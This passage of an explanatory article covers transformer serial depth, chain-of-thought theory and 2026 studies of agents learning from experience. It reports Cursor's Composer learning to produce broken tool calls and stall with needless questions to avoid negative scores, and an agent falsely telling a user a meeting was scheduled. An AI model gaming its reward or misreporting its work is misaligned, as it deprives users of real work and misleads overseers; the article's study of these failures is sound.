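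Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the general case as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the state after t inputs depends on the previous state and the new input. Each state therefore lies in a higher layer than the last. Their example is a 2025 conversation about a man called Fred, who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first advised on footwear for a river bank, then said that Fred would very probably find a cash machine there. In experiments, a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, settled on the river bank only in its deeper layers, and the shallower layers that processed the next question couldn't use that result. This may explain Gemini's mistake, which Mozer and colleagues say newer models make much less often.

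Counting layers is a rough way to measure depth, because a layer can contain more or less work. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead break the computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated that one pass takes at most 4,490 such operations in sequence for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

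depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each vector and S the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 values and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the text length adds only 60 operations to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. The length appears inside a logarithm because a computer can add a long row of numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

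### Parity and pointers

Adding in pairs also solves some problems that look sequential. The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Someone reading 1,024 bits from left to right would update the answer 1,023 times. But a computer can split the row into 512 pairs, find the parity of every pair at once, pair up the results and repeat. Eight bits take three rounds:

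1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 → 1 0 1 0 → 1 1 → 0

Each round halves the row, so 1,024 bits take 10 rounds, which fit easily into a few dozen layers. An even shorter method uses attention to add up the ones across the whole row in one layer, and the model then only has to work out whether the total is odd. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a task closely related to parity, adding up a row of numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 60. A four-layer model could still do this for 128 numbers in a single pass.

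Following a chain of pointers is harder. Suppose the accounts agent's ledger records that invoice 4 was replaced by 9, 9 by 2, 2 by 7, and so on for hundreds of entries, and the manager asks for the current version of invoice 4. Attention can look up one replacement per layer, and each lookup needs the result of the one before. Counting doesn't help, because changing a single entry in the middle can change the answer.

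This task also has a faster method. In the first round, every entry looks up its replacement's replacement, so 4 now points to 2 and 9 points to 7. After the second round each entry points four steps ahead, and after the third, eight. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can follow k pointers when every pointer leads to an earlier place in the text. For 1,000 pointers that is 11 layers. The paper also shows, assuming an unproved conjecture about parallel computing, that the number of layers has to grow at least in proportion to log k unless the model is very wide. A model with a fixed number of layers therefore has no shortcut that works for chains of every length, whereas counting is such a shortcut for parity.

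In theory this limit is generous, since 40 layers would be enough for hundreds of billions of pointers. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Mozer and colleagues make the same point about a similar proof. A model that has learned to look up one pointer per layer will run out of layers after a few dozen pointers. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models failed in a similar way on another task with a known shallow solution. They learned the part that counting can solve and guessed the rest, so they were right only a quarter of the time. The architecture allowed a perfect score, so the failure came from training.

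### What the theorems assume

Theorists describe a model's limits by comparing it with circuits, networks of simple gates that each combine some inputs into one output. A threshold circuit has AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that detect whether more than half of their inputs are on, which let it count. Work by He and colleagues builds on the earlier result that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one forward pass. The result assumes the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

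If the precision is fixed as well, a single pass can do less. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that the model is then no more powerful than a fixed-depth circuit without the counting gates, and such circuits can't compute the parity of long inputs. Parity is easy when the precision isn't fixed, which is a good reason to be wary of statements that transformers "can't do parity".

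He et al. use a puzzle about an object that can rest in 60 orientations. The input is a list of rotations, and the model has to name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't solve the puzzle by counting how many times each one appears. They conclude that, for long lists, no fixed-depth threshold circuit can do better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This depends on the standard but unproved assumption that such circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length of the input.

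*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids unproved assumptions altogether. The task is to apply L functions one after another, each to the result of the last, where the prompt defines the functions. A transformer with L layers can't do this whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d the number of values each head handles, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information a layer can pass along. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) has a simpler result, that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions if they have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters.

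A long enough chain of thought lifts these limits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* proves that a model with a fixed number of layers and T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but much more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length.

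The content of the chain also matters. If someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots, then He and colleagues proved that accuracy falls to what a fixed-depth circuit can achieve, however the developer trained the model. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel but give it no intermediate results to build on. On the orientation puzzle, small models that had learned to write out each intermediate orientation were always right, at every length up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, they were right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

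### How many intermediate tokens a problem needs

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for some problems, there is a limit to how much training can reduce the number of steps a model must write. They assume that a model can take in only a fixed amount of information while producing one token. Wherever the input is split in two, the model gets only a short summary of the first part, *a* bits long, plus a fixed number of individual tokens from it.

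Majority is the task of deciding whether a row of bits has more ones than zeros. If the model's summary of the first part of the row is *a* bits long, there are only 2^a possible summaries. Among more than 2^a first parts with different numbers of ones, at least two must therefore have the same summary. Some second part gives the ones a majority when it follows one of these two but not the other. Tomlinson and colleagues arrange the bits so that the individual tokens the model looks at are also the same, so the model gets identical information in both cases and answers one of them wrongly. They then extend the argument to models that write a chain of thought, and prove that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits.

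The same holds for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and for finding three numbers in a list, including the last one, that add up to a multiple of a given number. Following pointers takes more tokens as the number of pointers followed grows, regardless of the length of the list that contains them. Parity needs no chain under this model, because the summary only has to record whether the count so far is odd.

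The fixed limit on information is an assumption about how real models behave. A threshold circuit can decide a majority in one step, so the two theories conflict on this task, and the experiments are stronger evidence than either proof alone. GPT-5.2 used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the input on all three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more, and performance dropped substantially under a small token limit. The models often used far more tokens than the proofs require. Better training could therefore shorten their reasoning considerably, but its length would still grow with the input.

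### Where the limit falls for inputs of ordinary size

Most of these theorems concern inputs that grow without end while the model stays the same, so they usually rule out nothing for a prompt of a few thousand tokens. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt must be before the theorem about composing L functions applies to real models. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 heads of 128 values at 16 bits, so H × d × p is 57,344. The prompt would need at least 57,344^(2^112) tokens, a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. With only one such layer, it would still need about 10⁷⁶ tokens.

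The theory predicts which tasks will get harder as they get longer, and experiments can find the length at which a given model fails. He and colleagues trained small transformers on the orientation puzzle without a chain of thought, giving them the correct orientation after every rotation so that lack of feedback couldn't explain a failure. Models with two layers could track about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Training on longer inputs didn't raise the limit for the two-layer or four-layer models. The number of rotations grew faster than the number of layers, so the models must have learned to combine several rotations per layer, much as the pairing method does for parity.

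Larger general-purpose models did much worse on the same puzzle. The researchers described it in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and included a table of what each rotation does. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. These models have several times as many layers as the small ones that tracked 110 rotations, so having too few layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The small models had trained only on this puzzle and could store the table in their weights, while the Qwen models had to look up every rotation in the prompt. Much of the Qwen models' failure at four rotations is probably due to this lack of training, which fine-tuning could test. The small models' results suggest that fine-tuning would not be enough at 10,000 rotations.

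Writing out the steps helped the Qwen models only up to a point. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. On longer lists, no model was right more than 7.5% of the time. A chain of thought gives a model enough passes, but the model still has to get each step right.

On ordinary mathematics problems, He and colleagues had four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights write chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler before the models answered. On 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, with the largest model solving the most. Putting the chain's sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Putting the tokens in random order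 lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain.

### How much models do without intermediate text

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured this across many more tasks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use, without letting the models write any reasoning before answering. For each question, they estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would take. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time and found the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

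For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, it doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured a question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve it. GPT-5.5 answered directly about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed roughly 1,500 tokens.

Models that may reason at length have improved faster. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, had earlier reported a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks. At that rate, task length grows 16-fold in two years, compared with about 4-fold at a doubling time of 373 days. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. The comparison is imprecise because the two trends are based on different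 tasks.

The three-minute figure should also be treated with some caution. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many of the benchmarks, and some questions test recall more than reasoning. Some tasks also have long answers, and each token adds a forward pass. On the other hand, a model trained to reason before answering may do unusually badly when it can't, so the researchers regard their figure as a minimum.

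The direct answers improved although models have not become much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. The depth of OpenAI's models isn't public, but its chief scientist has said that its leading models, including GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If GPT-5.5 fits that pattern, most of the gain came from other changes, such as larger vectors, more stored knowledge and better training. Developers evidently hadn't reached the limit of what one pass can do, and they may still not have.

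### When a chain of thought helps and when it hurts

Kurtulush compared short direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought, using three models that have no built-in reasoning phase. The table gives the percentage correct, first for direct answers and then for answers after a chain of thought.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school word problems | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
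| MATH: competition problems | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU: knowledge in many subjects | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge: science questions | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval: short programs | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

The chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics tests, where each calculation depends on the previous one. Within a test, direct answers also got worse as problems needed more steps, while answers with a chain of thought stayed about equally good. On the knowledge and science questions, writing out reasoning added only 0 to 4.6 points, because more passes seldom produce a fact that isn't in the model's weights. Kurtulush cites a review of over a hundred papers that found the same pattern. There, 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in the question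 or the answer.

The results on programming are harder to interpret. Chain of thought raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by 29. But when answering directly, the smaller model outscored one more than four times its size, which suggests that something besides programming ability affected the scores. The limit on direct answers was also looser, at 256 tokens, because a model can't write a program in a few words, and a partly written program can store intermediate results. One researcher ran the study on small models from 2024, and some of the science questions may have been in their training data. The drop shows that always reasoning first can do harm, but not how often it would with a current model.

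### Designs that repeat layers

Developers can raise the limit by changing the architecture, for example to a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Repeating the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k without adding weights. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that OpenAI's newest model works this way. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the claim as a rumour. If it is true, the chief scientist's statement implies that the loops at most double the depth relative to GPT-4.

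Looping a fixed number of times raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The theorems of He and colleagues still apply, because a fixed number of loops gives a fixed depth. Mozer and colleagues point out that the state still moves up through the layers and eventually reaches the top. Some designs let the number of loops vary, so a harder question could get more of them.

Other designs carry a state from one token to the next. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the depth of a network that passes a vector along within each layer grows with L + T, where T is the number of tokens. If the model instead feeds its final vector back in as the next input, the depth grows with L × T, as it does with a chain of thought, but without the model writing any text. Mozer and colleagues consider recurrence of this kind necessary for tracking a changing situation indefinitely. Its disadvantage is that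 training has to go through the text in order, while a standard transformer processes all positions at once.

### What experience can change

An agent can learn which tasks need more than one pass, even though it can't add layers to itself. Suppose the accounts agent keeps naming an outdated invoice because it tries to trace the replacements without writing them down. The finance director's corrections show that its answers are wrong. If the agent retries the same cases and writes down each replacement, it will find that it makes fewer errors, and it can save that procedure in a skill file. For long chains, it would do better to save an instruction to run a short program that looks up the next invoice until it finds no replacement. The program can follow a thousand replacements without a mistake, and the agent writes only a few lines, however long the chain is. Code also avoids Tomlinson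 and colleagues' lower bounds, because the computer does the steps that the model would otherwise have to write out.

Experience can also show when reasoning is unnecessary. Sorting incoming emails by department probably takes one pass, so writing a page of reasoning about each one wastes time and money. An agent that records its success rate with and without reasoning on each kind of task could skip reasoning where it doesn't improve results. It would need enough cases of each kind to tell a real difference from chance.

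If the software harness accepts only "approve" or "reject" from the model, the agent has no room to work through a procedure it has learned. Someone who can edit the harness has to add a field for reasoning or a tool for running code.

Updating the weights can let a model do more in each pass. A two-layer model learned through training to multiply four-digit numbers without written working, and Ward and colleagues' trend suggests that large models still have room to improve in the same way. An agent that practises one kind of calculation every day might learn to do ten steps directly where it used to manage four. But for problems like the orientation puzzle, He and colleagues' results imply that every fixed model has a problem length beyond which it can't answer in one pass, and more practice with the same layers can't remove that limit.

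## What agents have gained from experience so far

Text files can hold job knowledge and many of the workarounds for architectural limits, so an agent that takes good notes should do better in its tenth week than in its first. In 2026, several research teams tested this by giving agents a series of related tasks, letting them keep notes, and comparing their scores with and without that experience. Some agents got worse and others improved a great deal, though part of the improvement did not come from learning.

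### The Continual Learning Exam

More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks in the *Continual Learning Exam*, which covers 89 jobs. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each one before it sees the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that builds chips around an old version of an open-source processor core. At level 1 it lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips, and at level 2 it uses the list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings. It then adapts the fixes to the old core, shows a security architect which of them matter, and writes a notice of known faults for customers.

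The designers linked the levels through five forms of knowledge that an agent can carry forward. The last column gives examples of what each form might mean for the accounts agent.

| Form | What carries over | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | How to use a tool or carry out a procedure | The steps for exporting the ledger |
| Data dependency | Results and files from earlier assignments | Last month's list of disputed invoices |
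| Strategy | Approaches that worked and mistakes to avoid | Looking for duplicates before paying |
| User context | Preferences of the people it works for | The director wants one page, not five |
| Domain knowledge | Professional rules and conventions | Two approvals above £10,000 |

Data, user context and domain knowledge are mostly facts. Tools and skills are mostly procedures, and strategy comes closest to judgement. The published scores don't separate these five forms, so we can't tell from them which kind of knowledge agents retained.

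The study covered 17 combinations of model and harness, with the weights frozen. Each agent worked through all 120 tasks in the same order, keeping whatever notes and skill files its harness allowed. To pass a level, the work had to meet every item on a checklist, which averaged 27 items. In one run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which section of the checklist it had failed, and could revise and resubmit.

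Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. In the second run it completed all five levels of 28 tasks. Sixteen of the 17 combinations did better with the second submission, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%.

### Why a gain from a retry is not yet a gain from learning

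Suppose the finance director says the totals in the accounts agent's monthly report are wrong, and the agent corrects them. The agent has learned something only if next month's totals are right the first time. The 5.3 points combine the effects of a second attempt, a hint about the current piece of work, and any lesson the agent saved for later work, and only the last of these is on-the-job learning.

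The five-level design also complicates the scores, because an agent that passes level 1 on its second attempt gets to try level 2, which it might have passed without learning anything. A single retry can then add two levels to its score.

The researchers describe a control that would separate the benefit of remembered lessons from the benefit of retrying. It resets the harness to its initial state before each task and keeps the model, feedback and number of submissions the same. They didn't run this control, and agents could keep notes in both of the exam's runs, so comparing the runs can't show how much the notes helped.

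Agents also gained little from a second attempt. Level 1 gives the cleanest comparison because every agent attempts it on all 120 tasks. The median pass rate was 55.0% with one submission, and the second added a median of 5.8 points, fixing roughly an eighth of the failures. If the failures had been bad luck, a second try with the same chance of success would have fixed more than half of them. Most failures evidently had a stable cause, and giving agents the name of a checklist section was rarely enough to remove it.

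Some of these causes may lie with the grader, a language model that agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were independent and it erred only by rejecting correct work, a perfect submission with 27 items would pass only about 42% of the time. The actual effect should be much smaller, because the grader also accepts some incorrect work and its errors probably cluster on a few items. But since a submission must pass every item, a single grading mistake can still change the overall result.

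The exam's failure analysis shows where agents stopped but not why. In the two-submission run, the median combination passed level 1 on 62.5% of tasks and level 5 on 8.3%. When an agent had passed a level, its chance of passing the next one rose from 55% after level 1 to 80% after level 4, although the average checklist grew from 19 items to 37. The researchers say that these figures reflect both learning and the fact that the tasks that reach level 4 are the ones the agent was good at from the start.

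### Games with rules that no model has seen

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did include a control without memory in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. A model is unlikely to have seen such rules in training, so it has to discover them by playing. Each agent played most games five times and the five hardest games ten times, with its weights frozen. The researchers repeated the whole series three times.

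The table shows how two models did with different kinds of memory. The score is the average over all rounds, on a common scale for the 20 games. The change is the average of the last two or three rounds minus the average of the first two or three.

| What the agent keeps between rounds | Kimi K3: score | Change | Claude Opus 5: score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
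| Complete record of earlier rounds | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons it writes after each round | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| A prompt and a small program, revised each round | 48.0 | +1.8 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Procedures taken from successful rounds only | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |

Keeping a complete record of earlier rounds added 16 points to Kimi K3's average and 12 to Opus 5's. Agents that kept nothing didn't improve, so practice within a round and luck can't explain these gains. They are gains from learning in the strict sense, and they came from leaving the old text in the context.

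More elaborate methods did no better than the complete record with Kimi K3, and two of them did slightly better with Opus 5. The elaborate methods can go wrong by turning thin evidence into a firm rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 agent tried a combination that failed. The method then added an instruction to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent with the complete record would have seen the single failure and could have judged how much it proved.

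The agents mostly learned facts about the game, but using those facts was harder. In a game about running a haunted inn, an Opus 5 agent correctly stated which guests must not sleep in which rooms, then assigned rooms one at a time until none was safe for a later guest. After that mistake, it kept rooms free in the next round for guests with few options, so experience had improved its judgement as well as its knowledge.

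In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change every round while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changes. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points a round when nothing changed and by 3.5 when the details changed. Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points a round to 2.2. In a game about winning over bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents remembered only which position on a menu had worked, and kept choosing it after the menu had changed.

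Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best student's peak score averaged 84.3 across games, compared with 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But across all rounds, Opus 5 averaged 62.3 and the best students 53.5, and Opus 5 improved more between the first and last rounds. The top students were better at abandoning a strategy that partly worked. After a poor round, they set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

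These results count against the strongest reading of Patel's argument that models don't get better with practice. But six months of office work might not fit into a context window the way ten rounds of a text game do.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Customers rarely explain rules to an agent, but companies often find out afterwards whether a case went well. *Learning on the Job* tests whether agents can learn from that outcome alone. The researchers work for The Memory Company and tested its own shared memory system, so their results call for the same caution as Zep's. Their agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents that the agent can search, and a request succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

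Each agent went through the full set of 97 requests four times. The baseline agent could search the documents but kept nothing from earlier attempts. A second group learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". A third group also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Model and feedback | Average success over four attempts | Requests solved at first attempt | At fourth attempt |
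|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 6 | flat |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 5 | 14 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 22 | flat |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 26 | 48 |

Corrections removed about 11% of Mistral Large's failures and 20% of Sonnet 5's, averaged over the four attempts. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts alone. Gains from verdicts were more stable, though. After a success, an agent with verdicts succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for one with corrections.

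The agents learned rules for particular requests, not how to handle bank customers in general. By the time an agent first attempted its last few requests, its memory held rules from most of the others, but its success rate was still about the same as the baseline's. The researchers think this is partly because each request depends on its own rule. When a request returns, an agent can reuse the answer it has stored, although it still has to recognise the situation because the simulated customer behaves differently each time. The stored rules also helped a different model. The gains therefore apply to a help desk that gets the same questions repeatedly, and are little evidence of how an agent would handle a new kind of question.

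The stored rules also helped other models. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it used rules collected by Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules from Mistral Large, a much weaker model. Mistral Large had solved a few requests that Sonnet 5 never had. On requests that only the other model had solved alone, the borrowed rules led to success about 31% of the time for each model, though one of these figures rests on only seven requests. The rules probably carried over well because their content came from the corrections, which left less room for one model's habits.

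### When experience makes an agent worse

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as new trainees in a simulated company, where they had to attend meetings, check accounts and ask colleagues for passwords. Day 1 and day 2 had the same kinds of task with different names, files and numbers. Between the two days, the agents found out which steps they had missed and wrote themselves lessons.

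GPT-4o completed 42% of the steps on day 1 and 36% on day 2, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 36% to 33%. The two models lost 11 and 12 points on easy tasks but gained 4 and 3 on hard ones. The researchers found that on day 2, agents often missed a different step from the one they had written a lesson about. On easy tasks, agents had few failures to learn from, and a few narrow lessons could mislead them. These are older models, and no agent did day 2 without the lessons for comparison, so some of the change may come from differences between the two days' tasks. Still, neither model learned nearly as much as a trainee would be expected to from a day of detailed feedback.

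Lessons can also become outdated after the agent writes them. Suppose a calendar program expects the list of participants in a field called "attendees", and an update renames the field "guests". *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on changes like this one. The program accepted requests in the old form without an error but ignored the field it no longer recognised. An agent that had scheduled a meeting before the update wrote "attendees" again, although the tool's description now listed "guests". The program stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled. An agent with no earlier experience read the description and used "guests".

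Experience helped most, and hurt most, when the documentation left something out. In some tests, the documentation said that a task's priority is a number from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, because they often guessed right. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded, while those whose experience was out of date succeeded 23% of the time.

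Xu and colleagues attributed this to experienced agents checking less. Novice agents looked things up when they needed to, but at most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. In a version of the test with complete documentation, agents succeeded after a change 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation and 26% of the time with ten. Memory files, retrieved notes and skill files all caused the same failure, though less severely than a record of the earlier conversation did. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small model also skipped checks once it had records of earlier attempts.

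Telling the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when it appeared next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when it appeared in the agent's general instructions, which agents mostly ignored by the later task. Reading the documentation didn't help when it was incomplete. Telling the agent to check the stored result after every change raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but more than doubled the number of model calls.

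The test services were small and artificial, and each changed in a single detail. But a clerk who had used the calendar for a month would probably notice that a box on the form had a new name. The agents had this information and the tools to check it. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results every time and nearly always recovered. The failure to check results is therefore a training gap, and experience of successful work made it worse.

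### Updating the weights from live use

All of these agents had frozen weights. Published results from systems that change their weights during use are much rarer. The clearest case is Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming editor. It retrains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to the model's work and releases a new version about every five hours. Cursor uses real users' responses because it finds the person supervising the agent far harder to simulate than the computer the agent works on.

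According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reported that, after this training, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, messages in which users sounded dissatisfied fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's figures for its own product. They are relative to unstated starting points, so we can't calculate what share of failures the training removed.

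Cursor had earlier used the same approach on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply about 1% more accepted suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, a judgement that would be hard to write down in a skill file.

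A model that learns from users' reactions can also learn to avoid bad reactions without doing better work. A daily.dev summary of Cursor's post describes two examples. Cursor's Composer model learned to produce broken tool calls, which spared it negative scores. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, presumably because users can't reject an edit it never makes. Both habits came from how Cursor turned users' behaviour into a score, and engineers had to find and correct them.

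All of Cursor's customers share Composer's weights. Updating them can close training gaps by teaching habits that most programmers want, but it is a poor way to teach one firm's rules. One firm may require two approvals, for example, and another three. No comparable results exist for a model that updates its weights separately for each employer. The nearest evidence comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues' small model, for which weight updates added little beyond what good records provided.

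### Weak methods or gaps that experience can't reach

If an agent learns little, either its method of learning is poor or its failures have causes that experience can't remove. Three comparisons, each using a single model, suggest that the method is the cause.

The most direct evidence comes from the simulated company. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o hints from a person, at several levels of detail, on some of the hard tasks. Its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas learning by itself over several rounds had added 0.04. The model could do most of the work once it knew how to approach it, but its own lessons had failed to capture that approach. The comparison somewhat favours the hints, since the person wrote them for those particular tasks, while an earlier lesson has to fit a task that has changed. Even so, new employees also learn partly from a supervisor's hints.

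Mistral Large solved more of the bank requests when it had better notes. By its fourth attempt, with a nearly full store of its own rules, it solved 23 of the 97 requests (24%). With Sonnet 5's rules it averaged 29%, so the weaker model could evidently use better rules than it had collected. SkillsBench found a sharper difference, as experts' skill files helped agents and files that the agents wrote in advance hurt their performance.

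The harness also affects how much an agent improves. In the games, Opus 5 improved by 11 points between its first and last rounds when it had a complete record and a fixed sequence of steps. With the same weights, it improved by 21 points in OpenCode, a harness that lets the model reread earlier feedback and run calculations whenever it chooses, and by 27 in Claude Code. The exam provides weaker evidence of the same effect. Six models averaged 28.2% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.8% in OpenClaw, with the same tasks and feedback, but part of that difference must come from how well each harness handles files and tools, apart from anything the agent learns.

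However, better methods would not remove every failure. Mistral Large never solved 62 of its 84 hardest bank requests, even though it received the correct actions after each failure and tried every request again. Sonnet 5 never solved 29 of its 57. In the published results for the same benchmark, the best models succeeded on about 40% of requests even with the necessary documents in their instructions. The remaining failures didn't come from missing documents, so a better memory for the bank's rules would not have fixed them. They may come from habits such as acting before the customer has finished explaining. Training could change such habits, but none of these studies fine-tuned a model on the failures that remained.

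## What share of failures learning on the job could remove

The share of an agent's failures that on-the-job learning could remove depends on which tasks someone counts, which model does them and what qualifies as a fix. On SkillsBench, with the same agents and scoring, the experts' skill files that Li and colleagues supplied rescued about 50% of failures in natural science, but only 18–19% in finance, mathematics and software engineering. Across all tasks, the rescue rate r also varied by model, from 4.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 38.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

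The share also depends on whether workarounds count as fixes. If the accounts agent learns to trace replaced invoices with a short program, its employer will consider the problem solved, although the model still can't follow a long chain in one pass. The share will be lower if we count only failures that new information removes than if we also count those that such programs remove.

### Tasks that need both knowledge and ability

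Even a well-defined percentage is easy to misread, as an invented example shows. The accounts agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds only when it has both the knowledge and the ability a task needs. It has the knowledge in 70% of tasks and the ability in 80%, and the two are independent.

| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | 56 succeed | 14 fail |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | 24 fail | 6 fail |

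Knowledge is missing in 30 of the 44 failures, or 68%. But if the firm supplies all of it, only 24 tasks start to succeed, which is 55% of the failures. The agent still fails the other six because it also lacks the ability. If k is the share of tasks with the knowledge and a the share with the ability, then

r = a(1 − k) / (1 − ka) = 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.44 = 55%

Shares that come from annotating failures are closer in meaning to the 68%. For example, *ACCORD* (2026) finds that GPT-5-mini acted before it had the information it needed in 11 of 30 failures on AppWorld. This count doesn't show how many of the 11 attempts would have succeeded with the information.

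*Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports a case in which one cause of failure hid another. The researchers gave a small model a harness that corrected its calls to other programs by consulting the programs' documentation. Calls with wrong names or types of input fell from 17.8% of failures to 9.5%, or from about 29 cases to 15. Yet total failures fell only from about 163 to 158, because errors in reasoning and planning rose from 43 to 54. The researchers think these errors rose because the model got far enough in more tasks for its weak reasoning to matter, not because it reasoned worse with the harness.

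### Overlapping gaps and linked steps

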